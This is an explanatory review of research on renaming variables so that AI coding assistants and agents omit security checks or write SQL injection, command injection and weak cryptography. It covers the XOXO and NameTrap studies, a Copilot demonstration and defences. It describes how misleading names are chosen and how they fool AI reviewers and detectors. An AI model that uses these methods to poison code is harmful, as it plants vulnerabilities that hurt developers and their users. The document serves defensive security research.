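Santos de Moura and colleagues found that newer models write more secure code overall. The share of answers that worked but were insecure fell by 17.5 percentage points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, to 13%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share, 28%, among the newest flagship models of the seven families they tested. The attack success rates from 2025 therefore can't be assumed to hold for current models, but these models still write some defences inconsistently enough that renaming a variable can affect whether they include them.

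### The Copilot demonstration

The eight-model experiment used a simulated assistant. To test whether a real product could fail the same way, Štorek and colleagues built a small polling website with Django, a popular Python web framework, and opened it in VS Code with GitHub Copilot switched on.

Django normally generates database queries, but it also accepts raw ones written by hand. A setting in the website's code, `USE_RAW_QUERIES`, determined which kind was used. In the researchers' scenario, the attacker knows that a colleague is about to add a search page and in which file. The attacker renames the setting to `RAW_QUERIES`, and the colleague later types the first line of the search page's code with a one-sentence description.

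Copilot wrote a raw query in both cases. Shortened, the two versions look like this:

```python
# With USE_RAW_QUERIES
raw("... LIKE %s", [f"%{search_query}%"])

# With RAW_QUERIES
raw(f"... LIKE '%{search_query}%'")
```

The first version sends the visitor's search text to the database separately from the command, so the database treats it only as text to look for. The second pastes the text into the command, so a visitor who types a quotation mark can end the quoted text early and add their own commands. This is called SQL injection. A search for "weather" returns the same results in both versions, so a simple functional test would pass. A search for "what's new" would probably cause an error in the second version, because the apostrophe ends the quoted text too soon.

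The researchers repeated the test in several Copilot sessions. Copilot consistently wrote the vulnerable query after the rename and never before it. The rename still worked when they moved the setting to another file and imported it. In 2023, GitHub had added a filter to catch insecure suggestions in real time, but it didn't block the vulnerable query.

This rename is a more realistic threat than those in the three printed cases. Shortening `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES` looks like ordinary tidying, whereas a reviewer might well object to a welcome-message function named after configuration. The paper calls its automatically found renames natural based on their CodeBLEU score, which was above 99 out of 100 for the security attacks on both commercial models. But CodeBLEU measures how much of the code stayed the same, so changing a single name barely lowers the score, even if the new name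 is absurd.

However, the demonstration is only one example, on Copilot versions 1.239 to 1.243. The researchers don't report how many names, settings or requests they tried before finding it, so it doesn't give us a success rate. The website also started with a setting that directed Copilot towards handwritten queries, which made this kind of mistake more likely. If Copilot had used Django's usual query functions, there would have been no handwritten command to get wrong. The researchers reported the case to GitHub, which addressed it before they submitted the paper. They believe that this particular attack no longer works, but we don't know whether GitHub fixed the underlying sensitivity to names or only this instance.

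### Whether the rename works with a different prompt

The search program tests every rename against one exact prompt. The researchers concede that a rename may fail with a different prompt, but they argue that their design shows robustness because every problem came with a different random set of context functions.

That argument supports less than it seems to. The results show that the search can find a harmful rename in many contexts, but each rename only had to work in the one where the program found it. To show that a rename works elsewhere, the researchers would have to test the successful ones with other surrounding code and reworded requests. The closest they came to this was moving the Copilot setting to another file.

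The models' brittleness also makes the attack unreliable. If a meaningless name can remove a check, a slightly different comment from the colleague might bring it back. Sternfeld et al. found that a stray character in a request could do either. In the constructed example, an attacker might find a rename that removes the second-factor check from `change_recovery_email` when the request says "update the recovery address", but the check might return if the colleague types "let customers change their backup email" instead.

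Štorek and colleagues reply that real projects may be easier to attack than their test prompts. They gave each model only three functions, mostly unrelated to the task, while an assistant in a real project collects more code, and the code is more relevant. An attacker would have more names to change, and those names might have more influence on the answer. Real tasks are also harder than short benchmark problems, so the model may be less certain of the right solution even before an attack.

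All of this is plausible, but a larger context might instead reduce the influence of any one name, and it may include the team's own safeguards for the model to copy. In CASE-Bench, which used real projects, giving a safeguard a neutral name lowered the secure pass rate by only about three percentage points. However, that test used one neutral name for each safeguard, and a search through thousands of names might find one that lowers the rate much more. Štorek and colleagues didn't run their search on a full repository, so their results can't settle the question.

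A colleague with access to the same files and assistant can make a good guess at the prompt, but someone who publishes code for strangers to copy can't. XOXO scored low when Chang and colleagues later tried it in the published-code setting.

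## Names chosen to suggest an insecure convention to coding agents

An attacker who publishes code for strangers needs names that have the same effect across many models and prompts. In October 2026, Chang and colleagues tried meaningful names. Their attack, NameTrap, renames identifiers in a public Python file so that an insecure way of finishing the file looks like the project's normal practice.

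In the constructed example, changing `mfa_passed` to `flag` only removed a clue, whereas a NameTrap-style rename would add a misleading one, such as a name implying that an earlier function had already checked the customer's MFA code.

### How the researchers built the traps

The researchers collected Python files from the 100 GitHub projects with the most stars. To find four types of weakness, they ran two scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, which compare code with patterns known to be risky. They deleted the lines the scanners flagged and left a gap for an agent to fill. They kept the first 50 files for each weakness, which gave 200 files from 31 projects.

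The researchers then screened the files separately for each combination of agent and model. The agent filled the gap ten times, each time in a fresh conversation with the file restored. A file counted as clean if none of the ten attempts triggered an alert for the target weakness and the agent had edited the file at least once.

The attacker's coding agent poisoned a clean file by renaming its functions, variables and parameters to fit a convention written for the target weakness. These conventions use names that suggest data is trusted or already checked, or that an outdated algorithm is needed for compatibility. After each round of renaming, a fresh session filled the gap in a copy of the file, and the scanners checked the result. If the scanners flagged nothing, the agent renamed more of the file, for up to ten rounds. The search stopped as soon as they flagged something, and the researchers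 kept the renamed file, with the gap unfilled, if only names had changed.

The poisoned files therefore contain no instructions or vulnerable code, and none of the seven analysers the researchers tried found a target weakness in them. The search is also much shorter than the one by Štorek and colleagues, whose program drew new names at random. Here, a language model proposes relevant names and can change many in one round.

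### Chosen names compared with random and neutral ones

The researchers gave six agents the poisoned files and versions of the same files with random or neutral names. The table shows how often scanners flagged the target weakness in the completed code, excluding the few attempts they couldn't analyse.

| Agent | Files | Chosen names | Random names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 10 | 56.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
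| OpenCode | 13 | 30.8% | 17.7% | 13.1% |
| mini-swe-agent | about 9 | 26.7% | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| Claude Code | 10 | 25.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Codex | 16 | 24.7% | 7.1% | 3.9% |
| OpenHands | 8 | 23.4% | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| Average | | 31.1% | 11.8% | 6.6% |

As a share of all attempts, including those the scanners couldn't analyse, the rates for chosen names range from 22.5% to 56.0%. All six agents used the same model, a compressed version of the open model Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters. "Claude Code" and "Codex" in this table are Anthropic's and OpenAI's agent programs running that Qwen model instead of the companies' own models.

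Chosen names did the most harm with every agent. Aider raises the average, but without it the three figures would still be about 26%, 10% and 6%. This is the pattern to expect if names suggest particular code to a model. Brittleness would explain why random names also did some harm, but so could the loss of any helpful clues in the original names.

One file in the Claude Code results shows both effects. The agent never filled the gap with weak cryptography in ten attempts with the original names. It did so twice with neutral names, six times with random names and seven times with names chosen to suggest an insecure convention. Most of the increase came from losing the original names or from the strangeness of the new ones, and the suggestion added little.

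### What zero in ten attempts can rule out

The original files have a success rate of zero because the researchers selected them for it. An agent can easily avoid a mistake ten times in a row and still make it fairly often. If it makes the mistake with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that would still produce *n* clean attempts at least 5% of the time is

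`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

For ten attempts, this gives a bound of 26%. The bound can be much higher, because a file passed the screen even if the agent edited it in only one of the ten attempts. It is 45% with five edits and 95% with one.

The screen and the search for names could together produce a "poisoned" file even if names had no effect. Suppose an agent writes the weakness into a certain file 10% of the time, regardless of the names. The file has a 35% chance of passing the screen. The search then allows up to ten trials, with a 65% chance of at least one alarm. About 23% of such files would therefore end up in the poisoned set, where they would still set off alarms 10% of the time.

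The random and neutral versions are better controls than the original files because they were made from files that went through the same selection. The 6.6% rate for neutral names may be no higher than the original files would show if the agents completed them again. Chosen names raised the rate by about 24 percentage points compared with neutral names, which is a fairer estimate of their effect than 31 points.

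### Names that had already worked once

The chosen names went through a trial before the test, but the paper describes no such trial for the random or neutral names. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the names' meaning from the benefit of picking names that had already worked.

That benefit could be large. Suppose 38% of random sets of names lead to the weakness in 31% of attempts, and the other 62% never do. Random names would then average about 12%, as they did here. But an attacker who kept only sets that had worked in a trial would always end up with harmful ones, and would see a 31% rate without choosing any name for its meaning. There is no evidence that random names divide up like this. A control that gave random names the same ten rounds, kept the first set that worked and tested that set would settle the question.

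Other evidence makes suggestion the more likely explanation for at least part of the gap. Shen, Xi and colleagues found that models' errors followed the meaning of misleading names, and they hadn't selected those names by trial. NameTrap's results also differ by weakness in a way that Chang and colleagues attribute to meaning. Averaged over the later tests with ten models, the success rates were:

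| Weakness | What the agent has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loading of stored data | Call a standard function that can run code hidden in the data | 28.2% |
| Weak cryptography | Call an outdated algorithm | 26.8% |
| Command injection | Pass text to the operating system's command line | 18.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | Leave out the step that makes text safe to display | 11.9% |

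For the two weaknesses at the top, the insecure choice is one ordinary function call, and it becomes the obvious choice if the names indicate that the data is trusted or that old systems must be able to read the result. For cross-site scripting, the agent has to leave out a precaution that the researchers describe as a strong default in web code.

A false name could do more harm in `change_recovery_email` than the bottom row suggests, though nobody has tested this. A missing second-factor check is an omission, as in cross-site scripting, but an agent has no strong habit of asking for a second factor when a customer changes an email address, so the false name would have little to override.

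### A handful of files behind each percentage

The file counts in the agent table are reconstructed from the reported percentages. These percentages fit ten attempts per file, and on that assumption the OpenCode results for all ten models add up to 67 poisoned files, the total the paper gives. The mini-swe-agent figures don't quite fit any whole number of files, but nine comes closest.

Some of the most striking results therefore come from one or two files. Aider wrote code vulnerable to command injection in 100% of attempts on two files, and Claude Code used weak cryptography in 70% of attempts on the single file already described. Ten attempts on one file show how an agent behaves with that file, but they are very little evidence of how it would behave with others.

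A few of the overall figures for the control names also disagree with the results for individual weaknesses. For Aider, the individual results combine to about 12% for random names and 10% for neutral ones, but the paper reports 20% and 8%. Recalculating all six agents this way lowers the average for random names to roughly 9% and leaves the neutral average at about 6%. The gap between chosen names and the controls remains, but the evidence that random names do more harm than neutral ones is weaker.

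The success rates also leave out every file that the attack failed to poison. From the original 200 files, the attack produced an average of about seven poisoned files for each of the ten models in OpenCode, about 11 in Claude Code and about 12 in Codex. Some of the other files failed the clean screen, and for the rest no set of names worked within ten rounds. The paper doesn't report how many fell into each group. A low yield isn't much of an obstacle to an attacker, who needs only one file that works. But 31% is far too high as an estimate of the risk from an arbitrary file with odd names.

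### An alarm is not an exploit

An attempt counted as a success if a scanner flagged the code. The researchers report no functional tests of the finished code and no attempts to attack it, so some of the flagged code may have been harmless. For example, a scanner may flag the old MD5 algorithm in a program that uses it only to find duplicate files, where security doesn't depend on it.

At least one combination of agent and model often produced code that didn't run. When Codex ran on Nemotron 3 Nano, a small Nvidia model, the scanners could analyse only about 20 of 100 attempts, and 11 of those contained the weakness. The paper gives both rates, 11% of all attempts and 55% of those analysed.

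Whether an alarm points to a real vulnerability also depends on facts outside the file. Loading stored data with a function that can run code may be acceptable if the data really comes from a trusted source. The attack relies on a false claim that it does, so the harm depends on whether an outsider can reach the data in the finished program.

The setting also favoured the attacker. The agent had to edit the poisoned file itself, at the spot where the scanners had once found a flaw. It didn't have to search a large project for the file, and CASE-Bench showed that agents often miss relevant code when they search. Most published files have no missing code at a dangerous point, though a starter template with unfinished functions could. If the hypothetical company built its account pages from such a template, `change_recovery_email` might be one of the functions left for the agent to write. The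 researchers suggest other routes, including tutorials, copies of popular projects and a pull request that tidies up names, but they didn't test an agent that reads a poisoned file and then writes code somewhere else.

### Ten models in three agents

The researchers then ran OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex with ten models each. The table gives the share of all attempts that produced the target weakness, for five of the models and on average across all ten.

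| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.0% | 30.0% | 11.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 29.1% | 30.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Average of all ten | 29.8% | 21.9% | 15.3% |

Gemma's alarm rate was 75% with OpenCode and 11.8% with Codex, but this doesn't show that OpenCode makes Gemma six times as vulnerable. Each combination of model and agent was tested on its own set of clean files, using misleading names it had chosen itself. A model that is good at inventing suggestive names will therefore also look more vulnerable. Some of the sets were also small. Gemma's 75% is 30 alarms in 40 attempts on four files, and Claude Haiku's 40% with OpenCode comes from one file.

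These tests had no random or neutral controls, which matters little for a rate of 75%. But GPT-5.4-mini's 5% with OpenCode was three alarms in 60 attempts, and the original files might have produced as many on a second run.

All ten models tested are small or inexpensive. The tests included no flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the results don't show how the agents that many professional developers use would respond. Larger models weren't always safer, since the largest Qwen model had a higher rate than the smallest in all three agents. GPT-5.4-mini did comparatively well everywhere, so high rates aren't inevitable.

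### Whether the names work on other models

A published file has to work on models the attacker never tried. Chang and colleagues gave the files poisoned with each model to the other nine, using the same agent. The command injection weakness appeared at least once in 171 of 261 model pairs (65.5%). For the other three weaknesses, the share ranged from 71.5% to 86.3%.

A pair counts as a successful transfer if the model writes the vulnerability at least once, which is a lenient standard. One pair qualified even though Nemotron wrote command injection in only one of about 80 attempts on files poisoned with DeepSeek.

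A more serious problem is that the paper reports no baseline runs on the original files for the transfer test. The screen had shown that the model that helped to poison each file did not write the weakness when given the original, but it had not shown this for the model that completed the file in the transfer test. That second model might have written the same weakness with the original names.

The results for cross-site scripting suggest that this happened often. In OpenCode, DeepSeek wrote the weakness in 90% to 100% of attempts on the files from each of the five models that supplied any. Five separately chosen sets of names are unlikely to all work almost perfectly on DeepSeek when most of them barely worked on the models that chose them. DeepSeek also supplied no poisoned files of its own for this weakness. The simplest explanation is that it usually writes vulnerable code in these gaps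 whatever the names are, so few or none of the original files passed its clean screen. That would also mean DeepSeek has no strong default of escaping text for the names to override.

The same problem affects the finding that files often worked better on another model than on the one that helped to make them, as happened in 58.9% of pairs for cross-site scripting. The model used to choose the names should usually be among the most affected if the names were the main cause, but often among the least affected if the baseline is the cause, since it is the only model known to have started with a low rate.

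Some of the transfer is probably real, because the same names would suggest much the same thing to any model that has learned from ordinary code. All ten models produced command injection when completing the files poisoned with Claude Haiku in Codex, in 5% to 55% of attempts. To measure the effect, the researchers would need results from each of those models on the original files.

### Requests in another language

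The researchers also repeated the experiments with prompts in Traditional Chinese but left the poisoned files unchanged. With the six agents on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, Aider's rate fell from 56% to 37%. OpenCode's rose from 30.8% to 36.9% and Claude Code's from 25% to 29%, while the other three changed by less than three points. Across the 30 combinations of three agents and ten models, the average rate rose from 22.3% to 27.7%.

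The attack doesn't depend on one exact wording. This is good evidence that some harmful renames are less fragile than the effect of a stray character in a prompt, although the agent's task was the same in both languages. The rise in the average is harder to interpret because the researchers screened the original files with the English prompt, and the agents may simply write less secure code when the request is in Chinese. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code also had mixed results, with the rate falling in 13 combinations and rising in 15.

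### Was the comparison with XOXO fair?

The paper also reports results for XOXO, the earlier attack by Štorek and colleagues, on the same four weaknesses. XOXO succeeded in 2.1% of attempts overall, and never for command injection or cross-site scripting. NameTrap's success rates in the same comparison ranged from 23.4% to 56.0%.

XOXO was limited to 200 queries, although the XOXO paper's security experiments used thousands per attack. At the rates of harmful renames estimated from those experiments, 200 random tries would succeed between 0.8% and 4% of the time, so a result of 2.1% is about what one would expect.

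The NameTrap comparison also required one particular type of weakness, while Štorek and colleagues accepted any weakness that a task's security test could detect. But the NameTrap comparison apparently didn't require working code, as they did, which should have made success easier.

XOXO did worse than plain random renaming, which averaged 11.8%. This is odd because a search through 200 candidates should do at least as well as one random try under the same conditions, so the conditions probably differed. XOXO may have changed one name where the random control changed many, or it may have run on a different model. The paper doesn't name the model, and says only that XOXO "does not distinguish between coding agents".

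The comparison does support the limited claim that an attacker who can run only a few trials will do better by choosing names for their meaning than by running XOXO's search for a short time. NameTrap needs at most ten rounds per file, although an agent may call its model many times in each round. It is still unknown which attack would do better if both had thousands of queries and the same model, and if working code were required.

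### No known use outside the laboratory

There appears to be no public report of an incident that relied on renaming alone. Chang and colleagues kept their poisoned files in isolated environments and published none of them.

Attackers have targeted coding agents by more direct means than renaming variables. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach their models. Users downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available in March 2026. The timeline in *Coding Agent Security*, by kenhuangus, runs from a researcher's test in April 2025, in which the agent Devin ran malware after reading a planted GitHub issue, to compromised packages in mid-2026. Malicious code and planted instructions take effect as soon as an agent runs or reads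 them, while someone who renames variables has to wait for a developer to request the right feature and accept the result. Attackers have therefore had little reason to use renaming.

Public records are a poor guide to how often this happens. The security non-profit OWASP publishes quarterly roundups of AI exploits, but the one for April to June 2026 covers only six selected cases. In August 2026, OWASP ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models for the third year running, despite few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

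Renaming would be even harder to find in such records. An investigator who discovers a missing check would need the assistant's old prompts to learn which names it had read. The flaw also wouldn't look unusual, because coding agents can introduce security flaws with no attacker involved. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) covers a test by the security company DryRun, in which Claude Code, Codex and Gemini built two applications under no attack. DryRun's own review tool found at least one vulnerability in 26 of the 30 pull requests. Claude Code introduced a "2FA-disable bypass", apparently a way to switch off two-factor login without the proper check. All three agents also wrote code to limit repeated requests but never connected it to the application.

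If the hypothetical company found a similar security hole in its account pages, the most likely explanation would be an ordinary mistake by the agent. Someone would have reason to suspect a rename only after restoring the old names, repeating the original request many times and finding that the agent now included the check.

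## What scanners, tests and reviewers can catch

After a renaming attack, a team could inspect the renamed file or the code that the assistant writes later. The renamed file works exactly as it did before, and the fault is only in the assistant's code. That code is therefore the better place to look, although a missing login check is hard to find even there.

### Scanning the renamed file

Chang and colleagues ran seven analysers on the files that NameTrap had poisoned and on the same files with their original names. Four were static analysers, which examine code without running it: Bandit, Semgrep, CodeQL and Meta's CodeShield. The other three were language models: CodeGemma, CodeAstra-7B and GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers prompted to act as a security reviewer. On the 67 pairs of files from OpenCode, none reported a target weakness in either version, and the result was the same for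 the Codex files. On the Claude Code files there was apparently one alarm, a false one that CodeGemma raised on a file with its original names.

The zeros for Bandit and Semgrep are not surprising, because the researchers had already deleted the lines that those two scanners flagged. Nor are the other zeros, because a static analyser looks for a dangerous operation, or for a path along which untrusted input reaches one. The operation had been removed from these files, and renaming variables doesn't put it back.

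The language models read names, so they could in principle have noticed that a name implied more than the code established. But the researchers asked them to find vulnerabilities in the code, and it had none. They didn't ask whether the names would mislead someone completing the code in the file. A model might do better with that question, which would be easy to test.

### How easily a reviewer could spot the rename

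Štorek and colleagues measured how small their edits were because they reasoned that smaller changes are harder to detect in code review. The unguided search changed one name per attack. In successful bug attacks on GPT 4.1, the guided search changed an average of 2.3 names in 6.1 places on HumanEval+, and 3.5 names in 8.1 places on MBPP+. The CodeBLEU similarity score was above 96 out of 100 in every full code-writing experiment except one, where it was 94.7.

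A reviewer could still notice a rename with a high CodeBLEU score, especially if it is the only change in a pull request. The same rename would be much easier to miss among 200 others in a general clean-up, even though the clean-up as a whole would have a lower score. The study had no human reviewers, so it didn't measure how many would have objected.

A reviewer may also notice a new name without seeing that it misleads. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* reports that deliberately misleading names can confuse human readers as well as models.

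### Scanning the code the assistant writes

Chang and colleagues counted a NameTrap attempt as successful only if it triggered Bandit or Semgrep, so a team that ran the same scanners with the same rules on all new code would have received an alarm for every successful attempt. The researchers recommend scanning every change an agent makes before anyone commits it, which is probably the cheapest defence available against the four weaknesses they studied.

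However, that definition makes the scanners look perfect, because the researchers counted an attack as a failure if the agent wrote vulnerable code that neither scanner detected.

CASE-Bench gives a better idea of how much scanners miss. Yu and colleagues ran two scanners, CodeQL and Joern, on 28,984 pieces of generated code that had passed functional tests, and compared the alarms with the results of real exploits. The scanners missed 40% of the code that the exploits broke. They also flagged 27% of the code that withstood the exploits, though some of those alarms may have been about flaws that the exploit didn't trigger. The researchers chose scanner queries to match each task's known weakness, an advantage that a team scanning unfamiliar code wouldn't have.

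The missed faults included off-by-one bounds checks, where the code contains a check that is slightly too weak. The redirect function that accepted lookalike web addresses in the XOXO experiments had a similar fault, so a scanner would probably have trouble detecting it too.

### Why no general rule finds a missing second factor

SQL injection is the same fault in every application, so a scanner can find it with a rule written once for each language. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) point out in *ABSENTIA* that access control has no such rule. A function that shows any logged-in user any invoice is a serious fault in one application but correct in another where users share invoices. A scanner would also have to examine the whole program to establish that a check is missing, since another file may already enforce the restriction.

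The second factor has the same problem, since the password-only `log_in` is faulty only because the hypothetical company requires a code from enrolled customers.

Duarte and colleagues tested several tools on 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws in 25 open-source web applications.

| Tool | Flaws found | Average reports per application |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 of 30 | Not given |
| Semgrep | 0 of 30 | About 213 |
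| General AI agent | 3 of 30 | 6 |
| ABSENTIA | 19 of 30 | 77 |

Semgrep's average comes from 6,398 findings across the 30 vulnerable versions. The general agent could take up to 200 turns to audit each application, but it used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered the job finished. ABSENTIA used the same language model but first listed the application's routes (the addresses and actions that users can request). For each route, an agent then worked out what the code was supposed to guarantee and tried to describe a request that would break that guarantee. A simpler version that only went route by route found 18 of the flaws, so this approach accounted for most of the improvement.

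ABSENTIA also produces many false reports. A stronger model checked a sample of its reports against the code and confirmed 51% of them, and a human security reviewer confirmed 42% of a smaller sample. A team would have to read dozens of reports per application and discard about half.

ABSENTIA also excludes attacks on the login process, so the faulty `log_in` is outside its scope. A version of `change_recovery_email` that lacks the guard neighbouring functions call is closer to the flaws it is meant to detect. But the 30 flaws concern who may see or change what, so the results don't show how well it would detect a missing second factor.

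### Tests for what the login must refuse

A team that knows its own rule can test it directly. This test covers the forbidden cases from the login table, plus an empty field:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("code", [None, "", "wrong"])
def test_enrolled_customer_needs_code(code):
    user = make_user(password="pw", mfa_enrolled=True)
    assert log_in(user.email, "pw", code) is None
```

The test calls `log_in` three times with the correct password but without a valid code. The version that checks only the password fails all three cases. The version with the extra `and code` refuses the wrong code but fails the other two.

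A test like this can be faulty, so the team should delete the second check from the correct version of `log_in` and confirm that the test fails. If it still passes, `log_in` is rejecting the customer for some other reason, such as a test account whose password doesn't match.

A `log_in` that always returned `None` would pass the test above, so the suite also needs the ordinary test in which a correct password and code start a session. This gap is easy to miss. Yu and colleagues had to strengthen the functional tests for six of their 145 CASE-Bench tasks so that the tests would catch code that refuses every request.

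Tests cover only the attacks somebody thought of. For 40 of their tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote three variations on the original exploit, and these broke 7.3% of the code that had withstood the original.

If the assistant also writes the tests from the same renamed context, it could leave out the forbidden cases for the same reason it left out the check. A developer avoids that risk by writing the tests from the company's written rule, ideally before asking the assistant for the code.

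### A rule for every function that starts a session

Tests of `log_in` don't cover a function that nobody had planned when they wrote the tests. Suppose an assistant later adds a way to log in through an emailed link, and the new function calls `start_session` directly. The team can catch this with a test that lists every caller:

```python
def test_only_reviewed_functions_start_sessions():
    callers = callers_of("start_session")
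    assert callers
    assert callers <= {"log_in", "resume_session"}
```

Here `callers_of` is a helper that the team writes to search the project's code. Any new caller makes the test fail until somebody reviews the function and adds it to the list. `resume_session` is the function that can legitimately accept a password alone, to continue a recent session.

The line `assert callers` makes the test fail if the search finds nothing, as would happen if a colleague renamed `start_session` throughout the project but left the old name in this test. Without that line, the test would still pass but check nothing.

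The faulty `log_in` would still pass, because it is on the list. A stricter rule would require every path through the function to `start_session` either to go through a successful `check_code` or to belong to a customer with no enrolled device. A team can write its own query for this in a tool such as CodeQL. Checking only that `log_in` calls `check_code` somewhere would not catch the version with `and code`, which does contain that call. The team could avoid some of this work by making `start_session` enforce the rule itself.

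A project-specific rule is useful only if the scanner applies it. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, examined 12 open-source security scanners built around language models and found 13 kinds of places where they could lose code or findings, often without notifying the user. In one, the documentation explained how to add custom rules, but the scan never ran them. In another, a scanner confused a project's own function with a built-in function of the same name, treated it as uncalled and skipped it. Renaming a function could therefore be enough to hide it from that scanner.

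A report with no findings can mean the code never reached the model. A team can check by adding the password-only login to a test copy of the project and seeing whether the scan reports it.

### Comparing what the assistant writes under different names

None of these methods shows whether a name caused the omission. To find out, a team can make a copy of the context with neutral names, send both versions to the assistant many times, and run the forbidden-case tests on all the code it writes.

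Suppose the assistant includes the check in 18 of 20 attempts with neutral names but only 9 of 20 with the current names. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives the chance of a gap at least that large in either direction if the names make no difference. The table includes two weaker results for comparison, and all the counts are made up.

| Check present with neutral names | Check present with current names | Chance of such a gap if names make no difference |
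|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.6% |
| 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 24% |
| 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 17% |

The first result is strong evidence that the names matter. The last could be luck, because each version was tried only five times, even though the percentage difference is larger.

A team that does this often will still get some false alarms by chance. Among 200 harmless renames, it would expect about one gap as unlikely as the one in the first row, and up to ten if it used the common 5% threshold. A real effect also doesn't prove an attack, because a colleague who innocently picked the same name would produce the same numbers.

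Comparing a file against a copy with neutral variable names can also miss a real problem. Changing `mfa_passed` to `flag` does harm by removing a clue, and the neutral copy lacks that clue too, so the assistant might include the check in 9 of 20 attempts with either version. If the version history contains the old names, the team should compare against those as well. For a file from a stranger, neutral names may be the only option.

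The neutral copy needs to be made carefully. In their experiments on misleading names, Shen and colleagues changed only names defined inside the code they supplied, left external names alone and verified that the program's structure was otherwise identical. Known safeguards should probably also keep their names, since giving a safeguard a neutral name made generated code slightly less secure in CASE-Bench.

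At a temperature of 0, running the same prompt 20 times adds little to running it once. The team can instead make 20 copies of the code, each with different neutral names. If the assistant includes the security check for 18 of the copies but not for the code with its current names, those names are unusual, though the reason could still be brittleness in the model.

Forty requests with 8,000 tokens of context each come to 320,000 tokens, which cost about ten cents at the price Duarte and colleagues paid for the open model MiniMax-2.5. Leading commercial models cost more, and an agent that explores the project for every attempt would read far more code. The time a person spends recovering the original prompt and writing the tests costs more than the computing.

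Once those tests exist, they will catch the missing check without any comparison. The comparison is therefore more useful for investigating a suspicious omission, or vetting a template that many developers will build on, than for checking every pull request.

### Whether AI reviewers notice a missing check

Many teams now have an AI tool review each pull request. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, tested whether such tools find the actual vulnerability or merely object to something. They compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with their own system, PRGuard, on 31 vulnerable pull requests. In 14, the code lacked a check it needed. In the other 17, either the fault was visible in the code or the pull request had deleted an existing check.

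| Reviewer | Missing check: blocked | Missing check: fault identified | Other faults: blocked | Other faults: fault identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 9 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek | 9 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 13 of 17 | 13 of 17 |

CodeRabbit and PRGuard blocked the same number of pull requests with a missing check, but CodeRabbit usually did so for the wrong reason. In one example from the study, a reviewer objected to the way a page displayed a secret and missed that users could reach data from other people's projects. Fixing only the reported problem would have left the serious one in place. CodeQL's standard security queries applied to 21 of the 31 cases and identified none of the vulnerabilities.

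CodeRabbit seems to miss some faults because it doesn't find the relevant code. It identified 16 of the 24 faults that a reviewer could establish from the files in the pull request, but none of the seven that required code from elsewhere. Before PRGuard proposes a fault, it collects other functions that perform the same sensitive operation and the guards they use. It then tests the proposed fault against the code in a separate request to the model. This approach should work well for `change_recovery_email`, because its neighbouring functions call `require_mfa`.

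The comparison favours PRGuard, though, because PRGuard itself had discovered 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities. Its other results also show that a check nobody wrote is much harder to notice than one that was removed. PRGuard identified the fault in all 37 pull requests that removed a protection, but in only three of the seven that left one out of an otherwise genuine security fix. An assistant that omits the second factor from a new function creates the harder case. Among 50 harmless pull requests, PRGuard wrongly blocked four when it ran on DeepSeek and five when it ran on GPT-5.5. CodeRabbit reviewed only six of the 50 and blocked none.

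Other products may do worse. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) found that the tool commented on typos and coding style but almost never flagged the serious vulnerabilities in the test code. That evaluation is more than a year old, so the current product may behave differently.

Renaming can mislead AI reviewers as well as assistants. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) tested 22 models and found that renaming made most of them worse at detecting vulnerabilities, whereas most static analysers should be unaffected. In *SoK*, renaming worked against every vulnerability detector tested, and a detector's accuracy on ordinary code poorly predicted its resistance to renaming.

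A name that makes an assistant leave out a check could also make an AI reviewer accept the omission. If a variable's name implies that an earlier function has verified the customer's code, both models may treat it as verified. No published experiment appears to have tested an assistant and a reviewer on the same renamed code. Giving the reviewer the company's written rule that enrolled customers need a code should help, because the reviewer would no longer have to infer the rule from names. The reviewer could also run the forbidden-case tests, whose results don't depend on variable names.

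## Defences in the model, the assistant and the application

Tests and reviews can catch a missing check only after an assistant has written the code. A company can try to prevent the omission by using a model that is less sensitive to variable names or by changing what the assistant sends to the model. It can also build the application to deny access when a check is missing.

### Training on renamed code

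Adversarial fine-tuning means training a model further on inputs that made it give wrong answers, paired with the right answers. Štorek and colleagues tried this on their three small defect-detecting models. They ran the renaming attack on every function in the training set and kept the renamed version if it reversed the model's prediction. If the attack failed, they kept the version that most lowered the model's confidence in the right answer. They added these functions to the original training data, trained the models on the combined set and attacked them again.

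| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Average queries before | Average queries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.2% | 99.4% | 259 | 57 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.1% | 99.9% | 229 | 30 |
| CodeT5+ | 97.8% | 87.4% | 177 | 444 |

After the extra training, CodeT5+ was harder to attack. The search needed 2.5 times as many queries and changed names in 13 places on average instead of 7.5, which would give a reviewer more to notice. The search still succeeded most of the time. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT seem to have become easier to attack, but this may be chance, because their results varied by about six points from run to run before the extra training.

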